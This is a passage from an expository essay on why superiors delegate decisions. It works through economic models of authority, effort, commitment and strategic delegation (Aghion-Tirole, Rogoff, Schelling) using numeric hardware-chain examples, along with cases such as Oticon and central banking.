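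The main limit on a subordinate's discretion under mission command is the "commander's intent", a statement of what the operation is for and how it should end. The Army wants him to understand the intent of the commanders two levels above him, so that he can act sensibly when his orders no longer fit the situation. Commanders must also make some decisions themselves.

This limit is much looser than Eisenhower's. He tried to list the circumstances in which a commander could act, while under mission command the superior sets the goal and the subordinate judges the circumstances. Mission command makes sense when unforeseen situations are common and a later order can often repair a mistake. It also requires trust, which a manual cannot create. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* quotes General Townsend as admitting that many soldiers found the idea "confusing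 or insincere", because practice could differ a good deal from doctrine.

### When there are too many decisions

The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke warned that a commander who keeps intervening eventually takes on more tasks than he can perform. This is true even if he would handle any one of them better than his subordinates. Economists have studied how such a superior should spend her attention using models of knowledge-based hierarchies, in which subordinates solve common problems and refer the ones they cannot solve to a specialist above them. Unlike Hayek's "man on the spot", these subordinates know less than their superior, but they are available to handle common problems.

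Suppose the hardware chain has ten branches, each with the same four kinds of problem. Anyone who deals with one kind must spend 50 hours a year learning about it and keeping up to date. Each problem a branch manager refers to the director takes half an hour of her time. The manager spends half an hour on a problem whether explaining it to the director or solving it.

| Kind of problem | Cases a year in each branch | Director's time if the manager refers them all | Manager's time to learn the subject |
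|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 600 | 300 hours | 50 hours |
| Late deliveries | 250 | 125 hours | 50 hours |
| Customer injuries | 12 | 6 hours | 50 hours |
| Disputes with the landlord | 4 | 2 hours | 50 hours |

If every manager referred every case, the director would need 4,530 hours a year, 4,330 to handle the cases and 200 to learn the four subjects. That is more than twice what one person normally works. If the managers learn to handle refunds and late deliveries, they refer only 160 cases in total. The director then spends 80 hours on those cases and 100 learning the two rare subjects. Teaching the rare subjects to all ten managers would take 1,000 hours of their time and save 180 of hers, so it would be worthwhile only if an hour of her time were worth more than about five and a half hours of theirs.

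If everyone's hours are worth the same, a manager should learn to handle a problem when it comes up more than 100 times a year in his branch. Better technology can raise or lower this threshold. If a video link cut each referral to ten minutes of the director's time, the threshold would rise to 300 cases and she would take over late deliveries. Better training that cut the learning time to five hours would lower the threshold to ten cases, and the managers would then deal with injuries.

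Sending problems to the manager first also makes sense only because it is hard to tell at first who can solve them. If customers could reliably label their own problems, an injury claim could go straight to the director.

The example leaves out conflicting aims. A manager might settle an injury claim badly to keep head office from hearing about a broken step, or refer refunds he could settle himself to save himself work. The director would then have to spend some of the time she saved checking which cases he sends her.

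Evidence from law firms suggests that the gains from such hierarchies can be large. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, used data on the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that organising problem-solving hierarchically raises lawyers' production by at least 30%. They found patterns generally consistent with their model, but the estimate depends on that model because they did not observe the same firms with and without a hierarchy. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, called the empirical literature "nascent" but thought it had so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

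A superior who has too many decisions to make and delegates none of them loses control. Aghion and Tirole point out that she has too little time to learn about each one, so she endorses many poor projects. They add that a project's rate of return doesn't count the time headquarters spends on it, so a firm should expect a higher return from activities it runs itself than from those it delegates. Some superiors may take on too much on purpose, to assure subordinates that they will not interfere.

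### Letting the agent act first

A superior who insists on approving decisions beforehand delays every decision, including the ones she approves. Under contingent delegation, the agent can act without waiting. In Aghion and Tirole's version, the superior reverses a decision afterwards only if letting it stand would do more harm than undoing it.

Suppose the branch managers place 100 special orders a year, and that waiting for the director's approval costs £50 an order. Of the ten orders she would object to, eight would lose the chain £200 each and two would lose it £3,000 each. If she approves orders beforehand, she stops all ten, but the waiting costs £5,000. If she gives up the decision altogether, the bad orders cost £7,600. If she lets the managers order first and can cancel afterwards for £600 an order, she accepts the eight small mistakes, which cost £1,600, and cancels the two large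 ones for £1,200, a total of £2,800.

Contingent delegation works best here because waiting is fairly expensive, serious mistakes are rare and cancelling is cheap compared with the worst losses. If waiting cost less than £28 an order, or cancelling cost more than £1,700, the director would do better to approve orders beforehand. If cancelling cost more than £3,000, she would never do it, so her right to reverse the managers' decisions would be worthless. No payment can undo an irreversible act, so she could only approve it beforehand or leave it entirely to the managers. Leaving it to them would be cheaper in this example only if waiting cost more than £76 an order.

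Decisions usually become harder to reverse with time. A paint order may cost nothing to cancel until the supplier has mixed the paint, and once a branch has advertised it, cancelling will also disappoint customers. The director therefore has to review orders while they are still easy to reverse. She can do this if she was just in a hurry or out of reach when the decision was due, but it is much harder if she always has too much to do. If she never looks at the orders, the managers in effect have the final say, even if the rules allow her to overrule them. One partial remedy is to have the managers report only unusually large orders.

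The use of nuclear weapons could not be reversed, and waiting for approval might have made any response impossible. Because presidents could not correct a commander's decision afterwards, they had to rely on restrictions they set beforehand.

### When the shortage is the superior's own doing

A superior who says she had no time to decide may have caused the shortage herself. Company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved are in the same position as Aghion and Tirole's thesis examiner, except that they could have started earlier. The National Security Archive points out that the American policy of keeping nuclear forces ready to respond quickly developed alongside predelegation, so the President's shortage of time resulted partly from how his government had chosen to prepare for war.

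Officials also had other ways to deal with a President they could not reach. In a March 1964 meeting, Johnson and his advisers discussed who would take charge in his absence, and later administrations drew up elaborate plans to keep a lawful successor alive. Burr regards these plans as another answer to the problem that predelegation addressed, but says the public record does not show whether they have replaced predelegation.

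The other ways of finding time also have drawbacks. If the director hires an assistant and together they find the best display twice as fast, h rises from 0.5 to 1, and it is worth checking until one day before the heatwave ends. This raises her expected earnings by about £980 over ten days but only about £180 over two, because little of the shorter heatwave is left once they find the display. An assistant is therefore least valuable when she has the least time. If she relies on the assistant's opinion without checking it, she has given real authority to the assistant instead of the buyer.

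Slowing the process down helps only if the organisation set the deadline itself, as a company does for its budget meeting. An organisation cannot postpone a deadline set by an outside event such as a heatwave. Setting rules beforehand saves time on the day, but the people writing them have to guess what will happen, and the orders that Johnson replaced in 1968 show how badly such rules can suit the actual situation.

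Even if the superior could have avoided a shortage of time or attention, leaving the decision to an informed agent may still be her best option when it is due, but this does not excuse her failure to prepare. The U.S. Army tells its commanders that they can delegate authority but not responsibility, and it expects them to give subordinates the information, forces and time they need. A commander who has not provided these is partly to blame for what follows, even if he was right to let his subordinate decide.

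## When keeping the decision would discourage the agent

A superior with enough knowledge and time to make a decision may still have a reason to delegate it. Suppose the sales director of the hardware chain wants a branch to start a sideline, such as hiring out tools or fitting kitchens, and somebody has to find out which sidelines would be profitable in that town. The branch manager could spend his evenings researching this, but he has less reason to if he expects the director to set aside his findings whenever she has her own view. Aghion and Tirole developed the standard model of this problem.

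### How the right to decide changes the manager's effort

The branch can start at most one sideline, from at least three that all look alike beforehand. Some are so bad that anyone who knows nothing about them would rather start none than pick one at random. The director's best sideline would earn her 1. The manager's favourite would give him a private benefit of 1, perhaps because he would enjoy the work or learn a useful trade. If the branch starts his favourite, the director earns alpha on average, the same measure of congruence as in the heatwave example. If it starts hers, his benefit is beta on average, which is 0.5 here.

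The manager chooses his effort, e. With probability e he learns what every sideline would bring, and otherwise he learns nothing. Effort lowers his payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit of effort lowers it by more than the last. The director learns everything with probability E, which for now is fixed at 0.4 and requires no effort from her. The manager's wage is also fixed.

If the director keeps the decision, the manager's knowledge helps him only when she has none. She then approves his favourite, since it will probably earn her something, and he gets 1 instead of nothing. She has no knowledge with probability 1 − E = 0.6, so a little more effort is worth 0.6 per unit to him. It costs him e per unit, so he stops at e = 0.6.

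If she delegates, his knowledge helps him even when she is informed. He can choose his favourite and get 1, whereas if he were uninformed he would take her suggestion and get 0.5. This raises the value of effort to him by E(1 − beta), or 0.2, so he increases his effort to 0.8.

| Who is informed | Chance if she keeps the decision | What she earns | Chance if she delegates | What she earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
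| Neither | 0.24 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Only the manager | 0.36 | alpha | 0.48 | alpha |
| Only the director | 0.16 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Both | 0.24 | 1 | 0.32 | alpha |

Summing the rows gives the director an expected 0.4 + 0.36 alpha if she keeps the decision and 0.08 + 0.8 alpha if she delegates. With alpha at 0.9, she gets 0.724 by keeping it and 0.80 by delegating. With alpha at 0.6, she gets 0.616 by keeping it and 0.56 by delegating. The two are equal when alpha is about 0.73.

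When she delegates, she loses control but the manager works harder. If his effort stayed at 0.6, delegating would lower her payoff by 0.024 at alpha = 0.9, because both would be informed 24% of the time and she would then earn 0.1 less. His additional effort is worth 0.10 to her, which more than makes up for the loss. At alpha = 0.6, losing control lowers her payoff by 0.096, and his additional effort adds only 0.04 because what he finds is worth less to her.

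Holding E fixed probably understates the case for delegating. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, the director also chooses how hard to look, and she looks less hard once she has delegated. Suppose that looking costs her 0.575E² and alpha is 0.9. If she keeps the decision, she still chooses E = 0.4, and her payoff after that cost is 0.632. If she delegates, she stops looking. The manager knows that the outcome then depends on him, so he makes sure he finds his favourite, which gives her 0.90.

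If the director keeps the decision, the manager can also become secretive. Suppose he already knows something that would make it easier for her to investigate, such as which sidelines have failed in other towns. If she is informed, she picks her favourite and he gets 0.5, but if she isn't, he has a 0.6 chance of getting his own way, so he is better off keeping quiet. If he has the right to decide, her knowledge can only help him, because he can use it when he has found nothing himself. Aghion and Tirole find that the reverse can happen when the two want nearly the same thing and sharing information takes some effort, since a manager who expects to find the answer anyway may not bother.

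### Whether this is lack of ability or lack of authority

In the table, who has the right to decide affects the director's earnings only when she and the manager are both informed. The only decisions she loses by delegating are therefore ones she could have made well. Under the sorting test, the reason to delegate is lack of authority, because she should leave the decision to the manager even though she knows as much as he does when it is due.

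But if she had known everything from the start, she would not have needed his effort. With E at 1 and alpha at 0.9, she gets 1 by keeping the decision and 0.95 by delegating it. Keeping it can be better even without complete certainty. With E at 0.95, she gets 0.952 by keeping it and 0.924 by delegating. The manager's extra effort under delegation hurts her in that case, because when he is informed she gets his favourite sideline, which is worth only 0.9 to her, and when he is uninformed she has a 95% chance of getting her best one.

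At the other extreme, if she has no chance of being informed, delegating makes no difference. She will approve whatever the manager proposes, and he knows it, so he works just as hard either way. In this example she gains by delegating only when E is between 0 and 0.875, and she gains most when it is about 0.44. The reason for delegating therefore depends on her probably being ignorant, which makes his effort valuable, and possibly being informed, which makes him fear being overruled.

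So the test classifies the reason correctly, but only because it is applied on the assumption that she is informed on this occasion. She made the arrangement partly because she expected to be ignorant, but she may be informed when the time comes to honour it. This creates a commitment problem, because by then the manager has already made his effort, and overruling him would give her a better sideline with no immediate loss.

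### Giving up a decision to attract or keep the agent

The dress code illustrated Aghion and Tirole's other reason for delegating, which is that an agent who gets his own way will accept less pay. This reason does not depend on effort. If both parties are informed and the agent decides, the principal loses B(1 − alpha) and the agent gains b(1 − beta), where B and b are what each would get from his or her own favourite option. When the principal can adjust the wage pound for pound, she should delegate if the agent's gain is larger than her loss.

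Suppose the director and the manager both know how each staff rota would work out. The director's favourite would earn the chain £1,000 a year more than the manager's, but he would accept £3,000 a year less in pay to set the rota himself. She should let him, and they can share the £2,000 gain. If he would also give up £3,000 a year to choose the branch's suppliers, but his choice would cost the chain £20,000, she should keep that decision.

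For this reason, the director should leave the rota to the manager even if they both knew everything about rotas from the start. This is a clearer case of lack of authority than the need to encourage effort.

The two reasons can also work together. In the sideline example, delegation raises the manager's benefit, net of effort, from 0.38 to 0.52. A director with alpha at 0.6 loses 0.056 by delegating, but she is better off overall if she can lower his wage by most of the 0.14 he gains. She can't lower it if he already earns the legal minimum.

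Aghion and Tirole think actual firms fit this pattern. Companies have tended to keep decisions that affect other divisions or the distant future, such as advertising, bargaining with unions and long-term investment, and to leave manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions. They acknowledge that this is weak support for the theory, because the divisions also know more about their own purchasing, so Hayek's argument would predict much the same.

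The model also predicts that neither reason for delegating applies when the agent fully trusts his superior. If beta is 1, the manager is as happy with the director's favourite as with his own. He doesn't mind being overruled, so he works no harder when she delegates and would not accept a lower wage for the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole observe that employees willingly give up authority to managers they trust, and argue that contracts or the law should protect employees from orders they find offensive, such as orders to cover up a scandal.

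### Why a promise not to overrule is fragile

The calculations so far assume that the director cannot take the decision back. Baker and colleagues study what she can achieve with only a promise. She tells the manager that she will approve whatever he proposes, and he works harder as long as he believes her. If she overrules him, he stops believing her and returns to his old level of effort.

With alpha at 0.9, the promise is worth 0.076 to the director each time a sideline decision comes up, the difference between 0.80 and 0.724. Suppose one such decision comes up every year. Her gain from breaking the promise depends on how they disagree. If alpha is 0.9 because his favourite always earns her a little less than hers, overruling him gains her 0.1, and she should keep her promise unless she discounts the future at more than 76% a year. But alpha is also 0.9 if they agree completely nine times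 in ten and his favourite earns her nothing the tenth time. Overruling him then gains her 1, and she will keep her promise only if her discount rate is 7.6% or less. A director who is about to retire would break it in either case.

It may therefore be better to promise less. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only when a project would do real harm. She gives up small improvements, but when she steps in over something serious, her subordinates have no reason to see it as a broken promise. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, study a principal with limited power to commit herself. They find that when the agent's bias is small, she should let him choose anything below a threshold, much like the cap on garden furniture. In other cases she does best to give him no discretion.

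The economist Oliver Williamson was more pessimistic. He asked why a large firm cannot do everything that a collection of small firms does, and intervene only when this would help. He answered that managers cannot credibly promise to intervene only for good reasons, because no court will enforce the promise. Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, considers this too strong, since delegation is common in firms. But he thinks the same difficulty explains what went wrong at Oticon, a Danish hearing aid maker.

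Oticon's market share had fallen from 15% in 1979 to 7% by the end of 1987. In 1991 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, removed most of the hierarchy and introduced what became known as the "spaghetti organization". Anyone could propose a project, and project leaders could recruit colleagues from other projects. A committee of Kolind and three other managers had to approve each project. Formally, a project only had to fit the company's business and show a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30%. The new organisation revived some forgotten development projects, which Foss credits with essentially saving the company from bankruptcy.

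But the committee still often stopped projects it had approved or changed who worked on them, and it wrote no general plans because it expected them to go out of date. In 1995, at a meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!", employees complained that the company talked of delegation but interrupted their work in ways that seemed arbitrary. From 1996 Oticon moved back towards a more conventional structure. Senior managers now started most projects and appointed the project leaders, which left employees with less discretion. But the managers also adopted an explicit policy of sticking to projects once they had approved them, so employees could rely more on the discretion they still had.

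Kolind believed that his committee often knew more than the project teams about whether a product would sell. Even if he was right about each project the committee stopped, stopping them may have discouraged people from starting others. Foss's explanation is plausible, but he relied mainly on two interviews and other people's accounts of the company, and Oticon had other problems. Employees joined more projects than they had time for, and some teams kept knowledge from one another because they were competing for resources. Foss thinks better project management could have dealt with the overcommitment without a major reorganisation.

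*Hands Off!*, a working paper from Copenhagen Business School, calls delegation credible when it is rational for managers not to overrule their employees and everyone knows this. According to *A Neglected Role for Organizational Design*, managers are especially likely to go back on delegation when conditions are uncertain, because they are tempted to adjust earlier decisions as new information arrives. Yet an uncertain environment is also where firms most need employees who know local conditions and respond to them.

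A superior can try to make intervention harder. She can sell the branch to its manager, but she then gives up the profits as well as the decision. Aghion and Tirole suggest dividing authority among several superiors who must all agree before intervening, or giving the decision to a middle manager whose aims lie between the owner's and the employees'. The middle manager will overrule employees less harshly than the owner would, which gives them more reason to make an effort. The owner also loses less than if she gave employees the decision.

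Promises can also become a burden over time. *The Burden of Past Promises*, a preliminary paper by Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014), models an owner who cannot see whether her preferred project is available and trusts an employee to choose it when it is. Under the best arrangement she can sustain, the firm starts out flexible and becomes rigid, and its profits decline.

### Why overload can be useful

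A director who cannot promise to leave the manager alone may be able to make herself too busy to interfere. Suppose she keeps the formal right to choose the sideline but takes on so much other work that her chance of being informed falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The manager then expects her to overrule him less often and raises his effort from 0.6 to 0.9. With alpha at 0.9, her expected earnings from the branch rise from 0.724 to 0.829, which is more than the 0.80 she would get by formally delegating with her chance of being informed still at 0.4.

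In this example, she earns less with a little knowledge than with none. If she keeps the decision and is certain to know nothing, she earns 0.9, because the manager makes a full effort and she approves the result. As E rises, her earnings fall at first, and they exceed 0.9 only if E is above about 0.89. But the benefit of ignorance depends on congruence. With alpha at 0.6, overload lowers her earnings from 0.616 to 0.586.

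Aghion and Tirole say there is overload when one more subordinate would reduce the firm's profit if all the others worked only as hard as before. They find that the best number of subordinates always involves overload. For example, suppose the director looks after three branches and has just enough attention to make E equal to 0.4 in each. The chain can open a fourth branch, which would reduce E to 0.3 in all four. Each branch costs 0.6 to run.

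With three branches, the managers' effort is 0.6 and the chain makes 0.372 after costs. Opening a fourth branch raises this to 0.564, because the managers know that the director is busier and increase their effort to 0.7. If their effort had stayed at 0.6, the fourth branch would have reduced the chain's profit to 0.312. The fourth branch is therefore worth opening partly because it takes the director's attention away from the other three.

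Aghion and Tirole note that a principal would do better still by committing herself to play golf, which would keep her away from her subordinates without the expense of hiring more of them. But nothing would keep her on the golf course when she wanted to investigate a proposal. Other work can keep her away, because she would lose something by neglecting it. A short deadline can have a similar effect.

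Overload thus makes up for a lack of authority by creating a lack of ability. The busy director approves a sideline because she hasn't had time to study it, and an observer that day would say that she lacked ability. Yet if the chain gave her an assistant who restored E to 0.4, she would be worse off, because the managers would again expect her to overrule them. Her shortage of time, which was a problem to work around in the previous section, is here the only thing that makes the managers believe she will hold back.

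The effect of overload may not last. Aghion and Tirole point out that superiors get better at monitoring with experience, so a firm may have to keep growing for its managers to stay too busy to interfere. Overload is also crude, because it keeps the director from noticing serious mistakes as well as small ones. A reputation for intervening only in serious cases would be better if she could maintain it.

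### Stopping the agent from guessing

More discretion can reduce an agent's effort. Aghion and Tirole discuss this exception, which a referee raised. Suppose the manager knows, without investigating, that running a coffee bar in the shop would give him 0.6 but lose the chain money. If the director gives him a free choice, he can fall back on the coffee bar, so finding his favourite sideline would gain him at most another 0.4. He therefore makes an effort of only 0.4, compared with 0.6 if she kept the decision. The director can avoid this by forbidding the coffee bar and delegating the rest.

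*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) works out the best limits when the agent has to gather the information himself. In the garden furniture example, suppose the manager's bias is still 0.1, but he doesn't know what the branch needs until he studies his customers. If he doesn't study them, he orders 0.6, which is the average need of 0.5 plus his bias.

Now suppose the director forbids every order between 0.5 and 0.7. An uninformed manager is indifferent between the two ends of this gap, and Ball and Gao assume that he picks the one the director prefers, 0.5. An informed manager usually wants an order outside the gap, so the gap hurts a manager much more when he is uninformed. This raises his gain from studying his customers by about 11%. If his effort rises in proportion, lifting his chance of learning the need from 60% to 67%, the director's expected loss falls from 0.043 to 0.035.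 Part of the improvement comes from his extra effort, and part from a guess that is better for the director when he learns nothing.

Ball and Gao find that when the manager's bias is small, the best rule always combines such a gap with a cap on large orders. The cap is higher than it would be for a manager who already knew the need, because freedom to order a lot makes knowing the need more valuable to him. If his bias is large, the director may do better with a simple cap below the order he would choose without learning the need. In some cases she should permit one very large order that both of them consider too high whatever the need is. He will choose it only if he learns that the branch needs an exceptional amount, and being able to choose it gives him another reason to find out.

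Under some conditions on the cost of information, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. An uninformed, unbiased manager would order 0.5, as the director would. To punish him for not getting information, she would have to forbid that order and accept a worse one. With a biased manager, she can forbid the order he would prefer when uninformed and still permit 0.5. In Ball and Gao's main numerical example, the best bias is never more than about 0.045, so the result doesn't justify seeking an agent whose aims are very different from the principal's.

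### When keeping the decision does no harm

All these arguments assume that the agent has to search for something his superior cannot specify beforehand. In other jobs, both sides know in advance what he must not do, such as steal from the till. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking then improves his behavior because he is more likely to get caught. A director who stops checking the till to show that she trusts the manager should not expect him to show more initiative. The arguments may also not apply to agents whose effort doesn't depend on getting their way, which could well include some AI systems.

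Performance pay can sometimes serve the same purpose as delegation. If the director can pay the manager enough for finding her best sideline, he will propose it even when he would prefer another. Aghion and Tirole find that such payments also increase his real authority, because she has less reason to check proposals he makes in her interest. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office left the mature businesses largely alone and relied on budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in newer ones such as medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Performance pay and freedom may therefore go together, and a superior may be most inclined to interfere where she cannot easily reward results.

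A superior who knows more than her subordinates can even motivate them by intervening. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) gives the example of Steve Jobs at Apple, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Apple's designers often described his interventions as motivating. Orzach and Quist's explanation is that Jobs noticed flaws the designers had missed and cared about good design as much as they did, so they could expect their work to end in a good product. The example comes largely from a biography and an article by the same author, but the reasoning can be checked with a calculation.

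Suppose the manager thinks of an idea for the branch, and the director can investigate it before deciding whether to approve it. Out of ten ideas, six would give each of them a payoff of 1, three would give each of them −1, and one would give the manager 0.5 and the director −2. If the director never investigates, she approves every idea, and the average idea is worth 0.35 to the manager. If she always learned the payoffs and rejected the ideas that were bad for her, the average would rise to 0.6, because the manager would avoid three failures and lose only the one idea they disagree about.

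Again, let E be the probability that the principal finds out, at a cost to her of E²/2. If she keeps the decision, she chooses E = 0.5, and an idea is worth 0.475 to the agent. If she gives him the decision, he uses her findings partly against her, so she investigates less and chooses E = 0.3. Because she investigates less, an idea is worth only 0.44 to him, and he puts less effort into thinking of one.

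In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior's knowledge lets her replace the manager's proposal with her own, while in Orzach and Quist's it lets her tell whether his proposal is any good. Orzach and Quist find that keeping the decision motivates the manager when most of the ideas she would reject are ones he would also regret. They argue that Jobs's attention to detail would have made him a micromanager if he had rejected beautiful designs to save money.

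They also find that a principal in their model delegates only when this motivates the agent. If real managers behave the same way, researchers who study firms that chose to delegate will find that delegation encourages effort, and may wrongly conclude that it would do the same in firms where the boss is closely involved.

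## When the superior's own choice would not be trusted

In most of the examples so far, the superior did better with an agent whose aims were close to hers. Political scientists use the term "ally principle" for the rule that a superior should delegate to whoever shares her aims. Bendor, Glazer and Hammond (2000) ask when a rational principal would follow it in *Theories of Delegation in Political Science*.

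A principal may know everything her agent knows and still gain by giving the decision to someone with different aims. She may have a plan she will later want to abandon, she may be bargaining or competing with someone, or she may have a personal stake in the outcome. In each case, other people act on what they expect her to choose. She delegates to change their expectations, and an agent with exactly her aims would not change them.

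### A plan the government will want to abandon

A government that wants no houses on a flood plain can announce that it will never build flood defences there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, defences are worth their cost and the government will build them, so people who foresee this ignore the announcement. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used this example to show that a plan can be best beforehand even though the planner won't want to carry it out later. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. The government's best choice changes because people have already acted on their expectations, even though it has learned nothing new and its aims are the same.

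The committee that awarded the two economists the Nobel Prize (2004) gave taxes and monetary policy as examples of decisions with this problem. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not require a greedy ruler or a divided public. The result also changed an older debate about whether central banks should follow fixed rules. Until 1977, according to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, the case for rules faced the obvious objection that a central bank free to choose could always adopt the best policy.

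Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out the standard version for inflation in 1983. Each year, firms and unions first agree on wages, based on the inflation they expect, and the government then sets actual inflation. If inflation is higher than they expected, labour turns out to be cheap and firms produce more. Output, measured as a percentage above its normal level, equals actual inflation minus expected inflation. The government would like no inflation and output 2% above normal, perhaps because taxes keep normal output too low. Its loss is

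½ × inflation² + ½ × (output − 2)².

If everyone expects zero inflation and gets it, output is normal and the loss is 2. But the government can then create 1% inflation, which raises output by 1% and reduces the loss to 1. Firms and unions can work this out. If they expect 1%, the government will prefer 1.5%. It stops wanting to surprise them only when they expect 2%, because the harm from a little more inflation would then equal the benefit of the extra output. Output is then back to normal, inflation is 2% and the loss is 4. The loss would have been only half as large if people had believed a promise of zero inflation.

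The government in this model makes no mistakes, so better forecasts would not help. As in the earlier central bank example, it gives up the decision because it lacks authority.

### Appointing a stricter banker

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Suppose the banker's loss is the same as the government's, except that the inflation term is multiplied by w. Inflation then settles at 2/w percent. If w is 4, inflation is 0.5% and the loss, by the government's own measure, is 2.125. A banker who shared the government's aims would have a w of 1, which would bring inflation back to 2% and the loss to 4.

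Rogoff showed that the most extreme banker is no longer the government's best choice once the economy can suffer shocks after people have agreed on wages. Suppose that a change in the price of oil is equally likely to raise or lower output by 2%. The banker sees the shock before he sets inflation, so he can soften it by allowing more inflation in bad years and less in good ones.

| Who sets inflation | Inflation and output in a bad year | Inflation and output in a good year | Government's average loss |
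|---|---|---|---|
| The government, or a banker with its aims | 3%, −1% | 1%, +1% | 5 |
| A stricter banker (w = 3) | 1.2%, −1.5% | 0.2%, +1.5% | 3.47 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0%, −2% | 0%, +2% | 4 |
| A government bound by the best possible rule | 1%, −1% | −1%, +1% | 3 |

The most extreme banker never lets inflation rise, so output absorbs all of a bad shock. He still does better than the government would, but a banker with w = 3 does better than either, and the best value of w is about 3.2. The government therefore wants someone who differs from it on inflation but still cares a good deal about output.

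In 1995, Carl Walsh suggested a different solution, paying the banker less when inflation is high. If each percentage point of inflation adds 2 to the banker's losses, a banker who shares the government's aims will follow the best rule in the table exactly. The government can then appoint an ally, but only because the contract makes him act as if his aims were different. It also has to enforce the contract in years when it is pleased with the extra inflation.

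### Sending someone else to bargain or compete

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by losing the freedom to give way. Suppose the hardware chain wants to rent a shop. The landlord would accept any rent above £40,000 a year, the chain could afford up to £60,000, and both sides know this. If the sales director bargains for herself, they will probably settle near £50,000. Suppose she instead sends a negotiator who loses his annual bonus if he agrees to more than £43,000, and who cannot contact her. A landlord who knows this will take £43,000, since he would otherwise lose the tenant. The director could have demanded the same rent in person, but the landlord would have expected her to give in.

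The tactic works only if the landlord knows about the negotiator's instructions and believes that the director cannot change them by telephone. It also fails if the landlord has used it himself. If his estate agent is not allowed to accept less than £57,000, there will be no lease, although both sides would have gained from one at any rent between £40,000 and £60,000.

One of Schelling's examples was "the conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation". An enemy might doubt that a president would carry out a terrible threat but believe that the commander would. Eisenhower's advance instructions on nuclear weapons fit this reason for delegating poorly, because he wanted very few people to read them, and an enemy who did not know that a commander could act alone had no reason to be more afraid.

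John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied the same idea to competition between firms. Suppose two merchants sell sand in one town, and the profit in pounds on each tonne is 12 minus the total they supply in thousands of tonnes. If both owners decide for themselves, each supplies 4,000 tonnes and earns £16,000. Now suppose one owner lets a manager decide, and pays him partly by the tonne so that he acts as if each tonne earned another £3. The manager supplies 6,000 tonnes. The rival, who knows how the manager is paid, cuts back to 3,000 tonnes to keep the price from falling further. Before the manager's pay, his employer earns £18,000 and the rival earns £9,000.

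The owner could not have got this result by announcing that she would supply 6,000 tonnes. If the rival had believed her and supplied 3,000, she would have done best to supply only 4,500, so the rival would not have believed her. A manager who cared only about her profit would not solve this problem, so she needs one who really cares about tonnage.

If both owners hire such managers, both earn less than if neither did. Each owner then does best to make her manager act as if a tonne earned an extra £2.40, so each firm supplies 4,800 tonnes and earns only £11,520. An owner who alone took the decision back would earn even less, £10,240. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices instead, an owner wants a manager who cares less about sales than she does, because rivals respond to his high prices by raising theirs.

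These results assume that rivals can see how the owner pays her manager and that she does not secretly change it. Few firms publish their managers' pay in enough detail for this, so strategic delegation is probably less common in business than in models. Delegating to an algorithm whose rules competitors can observe might be a more convincing commitment, as discussed in a later section.

### When the superior has a stake in the outcome

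Suppose the hardware chain is choosing a firm to refit its shops, and the sales director's brother owns one of the five firms that might bid. Preparing a bid costs £1,000, and winning the contract is worth £6,000. If the competition is fair and all five firms are equally good, each has a one in five chance of winning, so a bid is worth £1,200 on average and all five will bid. But if the other four think there is an even chance that the director will simply choose her brother, each one's chance of winning falls to one in ten. A bid is then worth only £600 to them, so they stay away. Even if the director is honest and knows more about shopfitting than anyone else in the company, she will receive only her brother's bid.

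She can solve this by recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision in which she has an interest and leaving it to someone who has none. American federal judges must recuse themselves whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". Since the rule concerns what a reasonable observer would think, a judge who is sure she could decide fairly may still have to leave the case to a colleague. The substitute must not share her interest, so following the ally principle here would be a mistake. He should also be independent of her. If the director asks her assistant to choose the shopfitter, the other firms will suspect that he knows which answer she would like.

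Recusal requires an impartial substitute, and sometimes there isn't one. In 1980 the United States Supreme Court decided a case about federal judges' pay even though the justices had a financial interest in it, because every other federal judge had one too. Recusal can also exclude the person who understands the matter best.

A blind trust deals with conflicts of interest differently. A minister who owns shares hands them to a trustee, who buys and sells without telling her what she now owns. She can then decide how to regulate banks without knowing whether she has shares in one. She keeps the public decision but gives up her investment decisions and the knowledge she would need to make them. Her ignorance is deliberate, like the overload that kept the busy director from interfering. Until the trustee has sold the original shares, however, she still has a good idea of what she owns.

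### Agents who obey and trustees who do not

In 2001, Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied the European Union, generalized the difference between these reasons and the earlier ones by arguing that delegation has two logics. When politicians delegate to save time or use expert knowledge, they want an agent who will carry out their wishes, and they should supervise him and correct him if he doesn't. When they delegate to make a promise credible, they need a trustee who can refuse their wishes, and the controls that would improve an agent's work would defeat that purpose.

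Majone's two logics correspond closely to lack of ability and to the kind of lack of authority discussed in this section. They also explain why people can disagree about whether a public body is working well. Suppose a finance minister complains that the central bank ignored her. That may be a failure if she delegated to the bank for its economists' expertise, but a success if she delegated so that it would resist her. Most central banks serve both purposes, since their staff also know more about the economy than ministers do.

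A trustee is harder to correct when he is wrong, because the government has deliberately made him difficult to dismiss. If the central banker's w turns out to be 30 instead of 3, the government's average loss rises from 3.47 to about 3.88. Governments can limit this danger by keeping control of the aim and delegating only the means. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, McCallum (2010), an economist who favours independent central banks, would have the American Congress choose a price index and give the central bank the technical task of keeping it roughly constant.

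### Whether the government can take the decision back

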